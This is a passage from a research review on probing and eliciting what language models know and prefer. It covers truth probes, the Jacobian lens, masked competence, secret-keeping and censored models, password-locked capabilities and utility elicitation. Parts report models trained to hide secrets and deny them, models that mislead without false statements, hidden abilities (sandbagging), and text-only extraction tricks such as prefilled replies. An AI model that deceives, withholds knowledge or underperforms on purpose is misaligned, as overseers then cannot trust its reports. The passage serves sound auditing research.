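Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements to the training set, together with negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose to only 53–60%. This is strong evidence that the classifiers had not found a general representation of truth. It does not show that the model has none, because the classifiers were small multilayer neural networks and may have learned a complicated correlate of truth when a simpler truth signal was available.

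*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the layer. Probes trained on simple statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0 (random guessing would give 0.5). This suggests that the early layers encode whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, and that the probe detects this regardless of "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also ranked negated statements correctly. A researcher who tested only simple statements would have no reason to prefer the middle layers to the early ones.

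*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence. Probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of those statements, on question answering, and on statements whose truth depended on a passage of text. Consistent truth directions appeared only in more capable models, so earlier failures may reflect weaker models as well as poor probes. The researchers did not test whether the models use these directions, and they caution that their probes may not measure truth itself.

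A truth probe could generalise perfectly and still be a poor test of what a model believes, because its training labels are based on whether statements are true, not on whether the model takes them to be true. If a model has learned a common misconception, a probe that correctly reported the model's belief would be marked wrong on that statement, and training would push the probe towards some other signal. When a probe is very accurate on obscure facts, researchers should therefore check for leaks before they credit the model with hidden knowledge.

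### Standards for a belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts words. Models are trained to predict well, but tracking what is true may help them do that. Similarly, evolution favours reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many matters. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model tracks the truth.

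Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: the readout should usually match the facts on matters where the model can be expected to know them.
- Coherence: its values should fit together logically. If the readout gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1.
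- Uniformity: the same readout should work across subjects, and not need a separate direction for cities and another for chemistry.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output.

Each standard is a matter of degree. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did reasonably well on accuracy but failed on coherence, since they treated many statements and their negations alike. Human beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, so an occasional contradiction would not rule out belief. But a readout that works on one topic and meets none of the other standards is better described as a classifier for that topic.

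Lies provide a different test, because the model should believe the opposite of what it says. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes on hidden states. Across 31 open models instructed or given incentives to lie, all four worked better in more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he had verified in the models' written reasoning. Both probes and a classifier using output probabilities did much worse on these models, possibly because they had partly learned to recognise prompts that invite lying.

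Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning remained strong, with an accuracy of 82% when lies and honest answers counted equally. Cooney notes that the comparison favours this detector because he selected beliefs that appeared in the written reasoning. The other detectors might do better on beliefs that don't appear there.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because it would correctly classify a misleading but true statement as true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false.

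### The same fact in different words

A readout that works for one wording of a question may fail for another. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's hidden state moves when the wording, format, context or language of a question changes. They used 4,411 facts and maths problems, 76,766 altered questions and 16 open models.

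For each item, they compared the hidden state just before the answer with the one for the original question. They removed movements common to all items, such as the general effect of asking in another language. Then they divided the remaining movement by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. If $\bar d$ is the result, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, their measure of latent state stability is

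$$\text{LSS} = \frac{1}{1+\bar d}.$$

An item scores 1 if rewording the question does not move its hidden state, and 0.5 if rewording moves it as far as the typical distance between two different facts. On factual questions, nine of the 16 models averaged below 0.5, so rewording a question often moved the hidden state further than changing the fact would. Some of this movement may have nothing to do with knowledge, because the hidden state also reflects how the question is worded. But the result is a good reason to test a probe on wordings it has not seen.

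Shi and colleagues then took items that a model had answered correctly in their original form and changed the questions in a way they had not used to measure stability. Qwen2.5-7B answered 83.8% of the more stable items correctly and 66.3% of the less stable ones. Stable hidden states may make correct answers more reliable, but a fact being well known could also explain both the stability and the reliability. Adding how far an item's hidden states moved to a classifier that already used the model, the type of fact and the type of change raised its AUC for predicting a changed answer by only 1.2 points.

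Stability did not consistently increase with size or accuracy. From the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 32-billion-parameter version, for example, average accuracy rose from 78% to 81% while LSS fell from 0.545 to 0.480. Inferring how firmly a model knows something from how often it answers correctly is therefore risky. Comparisons of LSS between models are also uncertain, because their ranking changes considerably when researchers compute LSS from only the final layer or from the raw hidden states.

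### Changing the hidden state

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers have to intervene. There are three common ways to do so with a probe's direction $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w, \qquad h' = h + \alpha w, \qquad h_2' = h_2 + \frac{(h_1 - h_2)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

Ablation, on the left, removes the part of the hidden state that lies along $w$. If the model uses this part to reject false statements, it should now accept more of them. Steering, in the middle, adds $w$ to the hidden state, with $\alpha$ setting the amount. Patching along the probe's direction, on the right, takes the part along $w$ from one hidden state, $h_1$, and puts it into another, $h_2$. For example, $h_1$ might come from a true statement and $h_2$ from a false one. If the model then treats the false statement as true, the transferred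 part was enough to change its judgement.

An intervention can affect a model's output for reasons other than the expected one. A large enough change to its internal state in almost any direction can disrupt the model, and a single direction may carry several kinds of information. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction, and check whether the rest of the answer still makes sense.

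An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose a model rejects a statement if either of two internal signals marks it as false. When both do, removing one changes nothing, although the model uses both. An ablation can also have no effect because it removes only part of the information, or because it acts after the model has used that information.

Shi and colleagues' patching experiment shows how much the layer matters. They replaced the hidden state at the end of an altered question with one from either the original question or a different question of the same type. At 40 to 50% of the model's depth, the model gave the right answer in 38% of cases with the state from the original question and 36% with the state from the different question. In the final quarter of the layers, the figures were 87% and 7%.

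They correctly conclude that the later layers contain item-specific information that helps recover the answer. But the model may already have chosen its next word by that point, so the patch may only carry over that choice. The tiny difference in the earlier layers also does not rule out that the model had already retrieved the fact, since it may have stored the fact at another position, such as the name of the person or place.

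### The Jacobian lens

With a probe, researchers learn a direction from labels and then test whether it affects the output. The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derives its directions from effects on the output.

The simplest lens applies the model's final step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as though the layers in between did nothing. But those layers may represent the same idea in different ways. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating how a small change in an earlier hidden state affects the final one:

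$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each number in $h_{\ell,t}$ on each number in $h_{\text{final},t'}$. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying a hidden state by this average $J_\ell$ gives a rough prediction of its effect on the final hidden state. The remaining operations are the model's own final step, in which "norm" rescales the result, $W_U$ turns it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

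The average is meant to find words that the model is generally ready to use, rather than a hidden state's effect in one particular text. Because the lens includes effects on later positions, a word can rank highly even when the model is not about to say it. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, and the lens shows "halfway" and "done" although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer.

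Apart from the rescaling, the score for a token $k$ has the same form as a linear probe. If $u_k$ is the token's row in $W_U$, then

$$u_k \cdot (J_\ell h_\ell) = (J_\ell^{\top} u_k) \cdot h_\ell.$$

The lens is therefore like a set of linear probes, one for each token, whose weights come from the model's later layers rather than from labelled examples. This means it cannot learn the right answers from the researcher, and it can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can also remove the specific direction $J_\ell^{\top} u_k$, or swap it with the direction for another word.

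Removing the whole set of lens representations left models able to write fluently but made more complex reasoning harder. This is evidence that models use these representations, but a particular word in a readout still needs its own test, because an average over many texts may not hold for a single text.

The lens also misses a lot. The basic version has directions only for single tokens, so it has none for "Volvo Buses". In roughly the first third of the layers, its readouts are mostly noise. Even if a word does not appear in the readout, the model may still represent the idea in a form that the lens cannot read.

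Researchers often also have to choose which words to look for, and that choice can determine the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes using the lens to predict whether a specially trained model would produce a certain marker. The median AUC across four sets of prompts was 0.531, close to chance, with a list of words from Anthropic, and 0.717 with an extended list. The best result was 0.821 on one set, but on another the AUC was only 0.516 even with the extended list. A researcher who tries several lists needs to choose one before testing it on new prompts, just as with the layers of a probe.

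### Removing truth and removing a falsehood

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared a probe with the Jacobian lens in Minerva-7B, a 32-layer open model for Italian and English. For each of 25 facts, they put a falsehood in the prompt in five ways. When they stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, Minerva made at most four errors in 25. When the question presupposed the falsehood, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", Minerva answered as if it were true in 18 of 25 cases. The correct answers to the direct request for the truth show, without any internal readout, that Minerva has learned most of the facts.

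Minerva made 29 errors on the 125 prompts. In 25 of these, the lens ranked the right word in its top ten somewhere in layers 19 to 29. The researchers then reran those 25 prompts with different directions removed from those layers.

| Direction removed | Answers that changed | Truth restored |
|---|---|---|
| Planted falsehood | 22 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| True answer | 12 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Random | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
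| Unrelated word | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Probe | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The probe had been trained to distinguish true from false premises on 640 prompts about 64 other facts. Each false prompt had a true counterpart that differed only in a name, so the form of the question could not reveal whether the premise was true. The probe's accuracy was highest in layer 10, at 77%, and was about 61% in layers 19 to 29.

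Davide and Collovà conclude that a model can encode truth in a way that a probe can decode but that does not control the model's output. Their experiment is weak evidence for this possibility, because we should not expect removing a truth signal to make a model correct falsehoods. If Minerva uses the probe's direction to detect false premises, removing that direction should make it detect fewer of them. The experiment could not have shown such a drop, because Minerva had already accepted the false premise in all 25 prompts.

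The direction of the true answer is the fairer comparison. Removing that direction also restored nothing, yet it clearly affects what Minerva says. When the researchers removed it on 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly, 99 answers no longer contained the truth, compared with three when they removed a random direction. The probe's direction needs the same test on correct answers. Researchers could also steer the 25 wrong answers towards "false premise" and see whether Minerva starts to correct them.

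The ablation may also have come too late. The probe worked best in layer 10, but the researchers removed its direction only from layer 19 onwards, where the signal was much weaker. By then, Minerva might already have used the information or represented it along other directions. The sample is also small. Even if the ablation restored the truth 11% of the time, about one experiment in twenty would find no successes in 25 attempts.

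The comparison of how well the probe and the lens *read* Minerva's hidden states is not quite fair either. In layers 19 to 29, the probe detected the false premise in 14 of the 29 errors, while the lens found the right word in 25. But the researchers searched the lens's output for a word they already knew, whereas the probe had to classify the premise without being given the answer. The probe also wrongly flagged five of 20 true premises as false, and the study gives no comparable figure for the lens. A word can rank highly in the lens's output just because it is related to the question. For a question about the *Mona Lisa*, for example, the lens showed the names of several competing painters.

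The result for the planted falsehood is more convincing. Two people judged the answers without knowing which direction had been removed, and the controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance of similar size would have worked. The ablation did make three answers worse. Removing the direction supplied by the simplest lens was almost as effective. It restored the truth in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the Jacobian lens, according to an automatic check that counted somewhat more successes than the human judges did. The Jacobian correction therefore added little to the intervention, though it may have helped with reading, since the simplest lens found the right word in only 21 of the 29 errors.

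These restorations show that the representation of the false word helped cause the errors, but not that Minerva had already computed the correct answer and was suppressing it. The researchers removed the falsehood's direction at every position, including where "London" appeared in the question. With the representation of that word weakened, Minerva may have computed "Paris" only then, from "capital of France". Removing the direction only while Minerva generates its answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

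## Finding what keeps the knowledge out of the answer

In the Minerva-7B study, removing the direction of a planted falsehood restored the truth in 11 of 25 answers. An argument for masked competence must at least identify what masks the competence and show that the competence appears when the mask is removed.

Either an obstacle or suppression can mask what a system knows. An obstacle keeps a system from expressing what it encodes, perhaps because the question is confusing, the response is hard to produce, or there is too little time to compute it. Suppression occurs when training or a prompt has led a system to withhold an answer it could give. The masks that psychologists have proposed for infants, such as a missing means-end skill or a poor memory, are all obstacles. Language models can have both kinds of mask, and removing an obstacle may not remove suppression.

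### Harder ways of answering

Hu and Frank looked for obstacles by testing the same ability in an easier and a harder format. They used 13 open models from five families, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. None of the models had been fine-tuned.

In two reasoning tasks, a model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. One task was to continue patterns in grids of digits. The other used trick problems. For example, if a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

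In two language tasks, the easier format used the probabilities a model assigns to text, and in the harder one the model answered a question about the text. A model passed the easier grammar test if it gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the harder version, it saw both sentences and had to say which was more grammatical. In the other task, the model had to predict the final word of a passage, with or without a question asking which word comes next.

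Models generally did better in the easier format, and the advantage tended to be larger in smaller models. This relation with size was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick problems. The Pythia family was an exception on several tasks, where the advantage was similar at every size. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training, and both abilities appeared earlier in the easier format.

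For the tasks scored as right or wrong, they measured the gap in log odds,

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{easy}}}{1-p_{\text{easy}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{hard}}}{1-p_{\text{hard}}},$$

where each $p$ is the proportion of correct answers. In the reasoning tasks, a large gap can arise without any ability at all. A model that guesses between two answers is right 50% of the time, but if it has to write the answer itself, it may be right only 1% of the time. The gap is then 4.6, although there is no competence to mask. If small models guess more, they will have larger gaps for this reason alone.

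The grammar task avoids this problem because a guesser scores 50% in both formats. The Pythia and OLMo models were close to chance when they had to say which sentence was better, but scored higher when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. This is good evidence that the question was an obstacle. The evidence that such obstacles affect small models more is weaker, since the grammar result was only just significant. Choosing an answer also isn't always easier than writing one. Hu and Frank cite a study in which models did worse at choosing, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately tricky.

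Children also understand more than they can say. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) cites a 2012 study of more than 100,000 children in which understanding typically came before production and exceeded it. Psychologists usually attribute this to specific obstacles, such as the movements that speech requires. In *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) proposed that the tasks themselves differ, because a child has to select one specific word to say it but can usually show understanding by choosing the right response from a few possibilities.

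They tested this on language models, which have no speech movements to plan. Models trained on text alone and models trained on text and images both showed the gap. As in children, it shrank with training and was larger for predicates than for nouns. The gap can therefore arise without difficulty in moving the mouth, though that difficulty may still add to it in children. The explanation resembles the graded account of infants' searching, because a representation strong enough for choosing between two pictures may be too weak for picking one word out of thousands. If so, a child who understands a word but can't say it has a weaker grasp of it than the term "masked" implies.

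### Recovering facts by reasoning

A model that answers immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation before its first word. Millière and Rathkopf call such limits test-time computational bottlenecks. Their example is Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation as many times as the researcher chooses. It was given a case in which someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars needed larger jars, and it had to work out what was too big. After a few repetitions it ranked "jars" higher, but after more it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher.

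It is less obvious why more computation should help a model recall a simple fact. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered encoded facts much more often than facts that were not encoded, which suggests that it mostly retrieves what the model has already stored. Some of the recovered facts might have passed a second test without reasoning, particularly encoded ones that had only just failed the first. But reasoning also made the models' correct answers more consistent, which luck on a second test would not explain.

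Calderon and colleagues also found that models have more trouble recalling a fact when the question reverses the order in which the source stated it. A model that has read that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which band first played there. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source and 74.0% when the question reversed it. For most models, reversed questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2, so it helped more with reversed questions, where recall was weaker.

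In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations for why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that writing more tokens gives the model more computation, regardless of their content. To test this, they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the improvement did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. More filler helped only up to a point, and on the first set performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

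The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. For instance, Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but it could when given the facts about other kings from its own reasoning.

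Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit over many attempts to the related facts, but filler seems to matter more for a single answer. In another of their comparisons, ordinary reasoning gave accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9%. If the two comparisons are equivalent, filler alone produced at least three quarters of the improvement.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the second set of questions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 32.2% when at least one was false. The difference is partly because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

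Models do not necessarily reason in the way that best helps recall. GPT-OSS-20B already reasons before answering, but *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling it to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of questions. The same instruction did not help on maths problems. A model's failure to recall a fact after one round of reasoning is therefore imperfect evidence that it lacks the fact.

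### Secrets and censorship

Suppression is useful to study because researchers can create it themselves and so know what a model is leaving out. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, using training data that did not contain the word. They could find the word both by prompting the model and by reading its hidden states.

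Their next study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two more kinds of secret. One model followed an instruction written in code but would not reveal what the instruction was. Another gave advice suited to a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. Before looking for the secrets, the researchers confirmed that the models used them. On a task that required its secret, each model performed about as well as an ordinary model given the secret in its prompt.

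A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret. It saw a reply from the secret-keeping model and the results of one of several methods. The best methods used only text. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. When the prompts asked directly for the secret, the auditor using these methods guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

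Methods that read the hidden states also helped the auditor in those two cases, but less. These included the simplest lens and sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into more interpretable parts. When the prompts asked directly for the secret word, almost no method worked. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the text-only methods did better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

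Success rates are comparable between methods for the same secret, but not between different secrets, because the auditor could guess the gender correctly half the time and had five attempts at the coded instruction.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internal methods did less well because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its hidden states may not contain the secret at that moment. The internal methods helped considerably when the prompts were ordinary requests that required the model to use its secret. A failed readout may therefore mean only that the researcher looked when the model wasn't using the secret.

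The researchers also applied the same internal methods to the original models, before the training that gave them secrets. This helped the auditor only with the coded instruction, and only slightly, because the original model could already partly decode it. In an earlier draft, the internal methods looked much better because nearly all the training examples were about the secret, which left an unusually obvious trace in the hidden states. Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data removed this advantage.

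Models with artificial secrets may be easier or harder to read than models that withhold information for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied Chinese models that often refuse or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they had the information. The researchers tested them on 90 questions, using more than 1,500 facts that an uncensored model supplied and another model checked.

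The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning on examples of honesty about other subjects and 73% afterward. Those examples contained none of the hidden facts, so the model could not have learned the facts from them.

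Some text-only methods also worked well. In one, the model continued a document in which a censored AI had just replied and an unbiased AI was about to reply. In another, the researchers put 16 truthful answers to other questions into the prompt. Both methods worked on much larger models too, including DeepSeek-R1. But even random, unrelated conversations in the prompt made the Qwen3 models more honest, so the suppression seems to depend on the context in which a question is asked.

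Switching reasoning on made no significant difference to honesty. This comparison rests mainly on the 32-billion-parameter model, because the smaller one reasons even when researchers try to stop it. The result still contrasts with the studies of ordinary factual recall, where reasoning helped a lot. Extra computation can help a model retrieve a fact, but if the model has learned to withhold an answer, its reasoning may lead it to do so.

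Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked the censored model to judge it, its verdicts were nearly as accurate as those of an uncensored model. Probes did about as well as this method for the smaller model and worse for the larger one. The wording mattered greatly, because when the researchers asked the smaller model whether its own last response had been inaccurate, it reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

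Researchers are less certain what these models know than what the secret-keeping models know. The facts are documented, but nobody has an independent record of which ones Qwen3 learned. A model playing an unbiased critic might also guess facts it never learned, such as restrictions on religion. Researchers could measure this by asking about invented events and counting the plausible accusations the model makes up.

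### Testing a proposed mask

These studies suggest a general procedure:

1. Name the mask and say in advance which failures it should cause.
2. Find help that removes the mask without supplying the answer or a new clue to it.
3. Measure how much the help improves the system's performance.
4. Give the same help to a control that lacks the competence. This could be the original model without the secret, or the same model asked about facts it never learned.
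5. Subtract the control's improvement:

$$\text{unmasking effect} = (T_{\text{help}} - T_{\text{none}}) - (C_{\text{help}} - C_{\text{none}}),$$

where $T$ is the score of the system under test and $C$ that of the control.

Suppose a hint raises a model's score from 20% to 60%, but also raises the score of a model that never learned the subject from 20% to 50%. Then only 10 of the 40 points gained are evidence of masked competence.

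If the help has no effect, the competence may be absent, but the researcher may also have misidentified what masks it or chosen help that doesn't work. A second control can reduce this doubt by checking that the help works where the competence is certainly present. Training infants to pull a towel passed this check, because they then pulled the towel to get toys they could see.

The control in step 4 can be hard to find because it has to resemble the system under test in everything except the competence, and a model that never learned a subject usually differs in other ways too. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing facts that one model has encoded with facts it hasn't, as long as they can tell which are which without relying on the test in question.

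### Fine-tuning as the hard case

Fine-tuning is the most powerful kind of help, but it can also teach the model new abilities. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) say that training elicits a capability if it increases the reliability of behaviour that the model could already produce in a reasonable number of attempts, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach.

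They show how much training can change a model's answers just by reweighting them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best compromise is

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012 when asked who makes the B58. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, "Volvo" becomes the likelier of the two once $1/\beta$ exceeds $\ln(0.761/0.012) \approx 4.15$.

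This is elicitation by Li and Liu's definition, since Gemma could already produce "Volvo". But the reward indicates which answer is right, so a model that had only included "Volvo" among its guesses would also learn to give it. Success on this question after training would therefore not show that Gemma had known the answer.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond Reasoning* by removing every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. They trained three open models by rewarding right answers given without reasoning. The table gives the models' accuracy before and after training, in per cent.

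| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Training could not have taught the models these answers, so most of the improvement must come from what they already encoded. Some may come from learning what sort of answer the questions call for, such as a full date rather than a year. But accuracy also rose when the researchers trained a model on one of the first three sets and tested it on another, so learning the sort of answer is less likely to explain the whole improvement.

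The effect depended on how often a model had produced the right answer before training. Among test questions the model initially got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of 128 sampled answers had been right, and 6 to 13% of those where none had been. Interpreting the lower figure would require knowing how often the trained models guess correctly about facts they never learned.

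With 256 attempts, the original models could produce most of the answers that training had made reliable. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that training made the models more likely to give answers they already had, instead of adding new ones. But with that many attempts, a model could also find the right answer by guessing. If it knew only that something happened within a certain 50-year period, 256 random picks from those years would include the right one 99% of the time. The improvement on unseen facts is better evidence, because practice on other questions can't help a model guess the right year.

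Separating the training and test questions works for facts, because one fact rarely reveals another, but not for skills. A model that practises addition on some numbers may learn to add others, so success on new sums cannot show whether it could add before the training.

To test whether a model already has a skill, researchers can train it on demonstrations from a teacher that lacks that skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that show some abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning these models on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, made them perform better than Llama 7B. A student can improve a little on its teacher by averaging out the teacher's random mistakes, but a large improvement has to come mainly from abilities the student already had.

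Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model learns from its training examples, since the final accuracy may be the same whether training taught a skill or unlocked it. Their measure is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right].$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the prediction loss, in bits, on the $i$-th label after training on the earlier ones, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on a new label after training ends.

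Two models might start by guessing on a yes/no task, at 1 bit per label, and finish at 0.1 bits. If one improves suddenly after 10 examples, it has absorbed about $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ bits. If the other improves steadily over 2,000 examples, its average excess is 0.45 bits per label and its total is about 900. The first model probably already had the skill and needed to learn only what the task was. But Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can sometimes settle which of many possible rules applies, so a simple enough skill might also take few bits to teach.

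### Excuses for failure

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence. They describe three reasons a competent model might fail: task demands, limits on computation, and interference between processes inside the model. As an example of interference, small networks that learn a form of addition can develop a general method but keep relying on memorised answers, so their accuracy on new sums stays poor until they lose those answers.

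Comparisons with people can be unfair for simpler reasons. In one study, people outperformed language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

The opposite error is to excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf judge competence under ideal conditions, so someone determined to call a model competent can always imagine better conditions. They offer one restriction, which is that a failure can be excused only if its cause lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. If a model adds badly because its method of addition is faulty, the failure counts against its competence. To apply this restriction, researchers need to know something about how the model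 works, which is one reason to study its internal states even when text-only methods recover more.

The results on SimpleQA don't settle whether the models lack the facts or fail to use them. Yang and colleagues tried four training methods, and none meaningfully improved performance on these questions, which might suggest that the models had never learned the facts. But reasoning helped Gemini and Qwen3-32B with a corrected subset of the same questions. Those are different and more capable models, but a lack of computation could be an obstacle for the smaller ones too. To test this, researchers could let Llama reason before it answers, and compare its improvement on SimpleQA with its improvement on facts too recent for it to have learned. If the two improvements are equal, a lack of computation does not explain the failure.

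## Reading preferences that a model's words or choices contradict

When a probe and a model's answer disagree about a fact, such as who makes the Volvo B58, we can check outside records to see which is right. No such records exist for a model's preferences, such as whether it would rather write a story or solve an equation, so the only evidence is what the model says, what it chooses and what its hidden states contain.

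Economists have a similar problem with people, whose stated preferences (what they report) often diverge from their revealed preferences (what their choices imply). Someone may say that relationships matter more than income and still take the better-paid job, and it isn't obvious whether the statement or the choice is the better guide to what they want. For language models, "preference" usually just means a stable tendency to pick some options over others, whether or not the model feels anything.

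### From choices to a scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to pick the outcome they would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

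They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much the model favours each outcome, that would best explain the choices. Their method treats the utility of an outcome $x$ as varying from one occasion to the next, with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. If the variation is normal, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

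where $\Phi(z)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Suppose the options are writing a story, solving an equation and writing a scam email. A model picks the story over the equation 69% of the time, and the equation over the scam email 84% of the time. Let each variance be ½, so that the denominator is 1. Since $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$ and $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$, the story's mean utility is 0.5 above the equation's, and the equation's is 1 above the scam email's. On this scale, the model should pick the story over the scam email $\Phi(1.5) \approx 93\%$ of the time. If it does, one scale describes all three choices. If it usually picks the scam email over the story, its preferences are circular and no set of utilities can fit them.

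Only differences between utilities matter here, since adding 10 to all of them doesn't change any of the probabilities. The task with the highest utility may therefore be one the model likes or just the least bad option.

A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The figure was below 1% in the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in them. But a model could make perfectly coherent choices by following a rule unrelated to preference. For example, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that models can rank things alphabetically almost without error. Coherence shows that the choices follow some scale, but showing what the scale measures takes other evidence.

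A model's choices can also contradict what it says about itself. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright. Both the choices and the denial are outputs, and no record shows which of them misrepresents GPT-4o.

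### A direction that predicts choices

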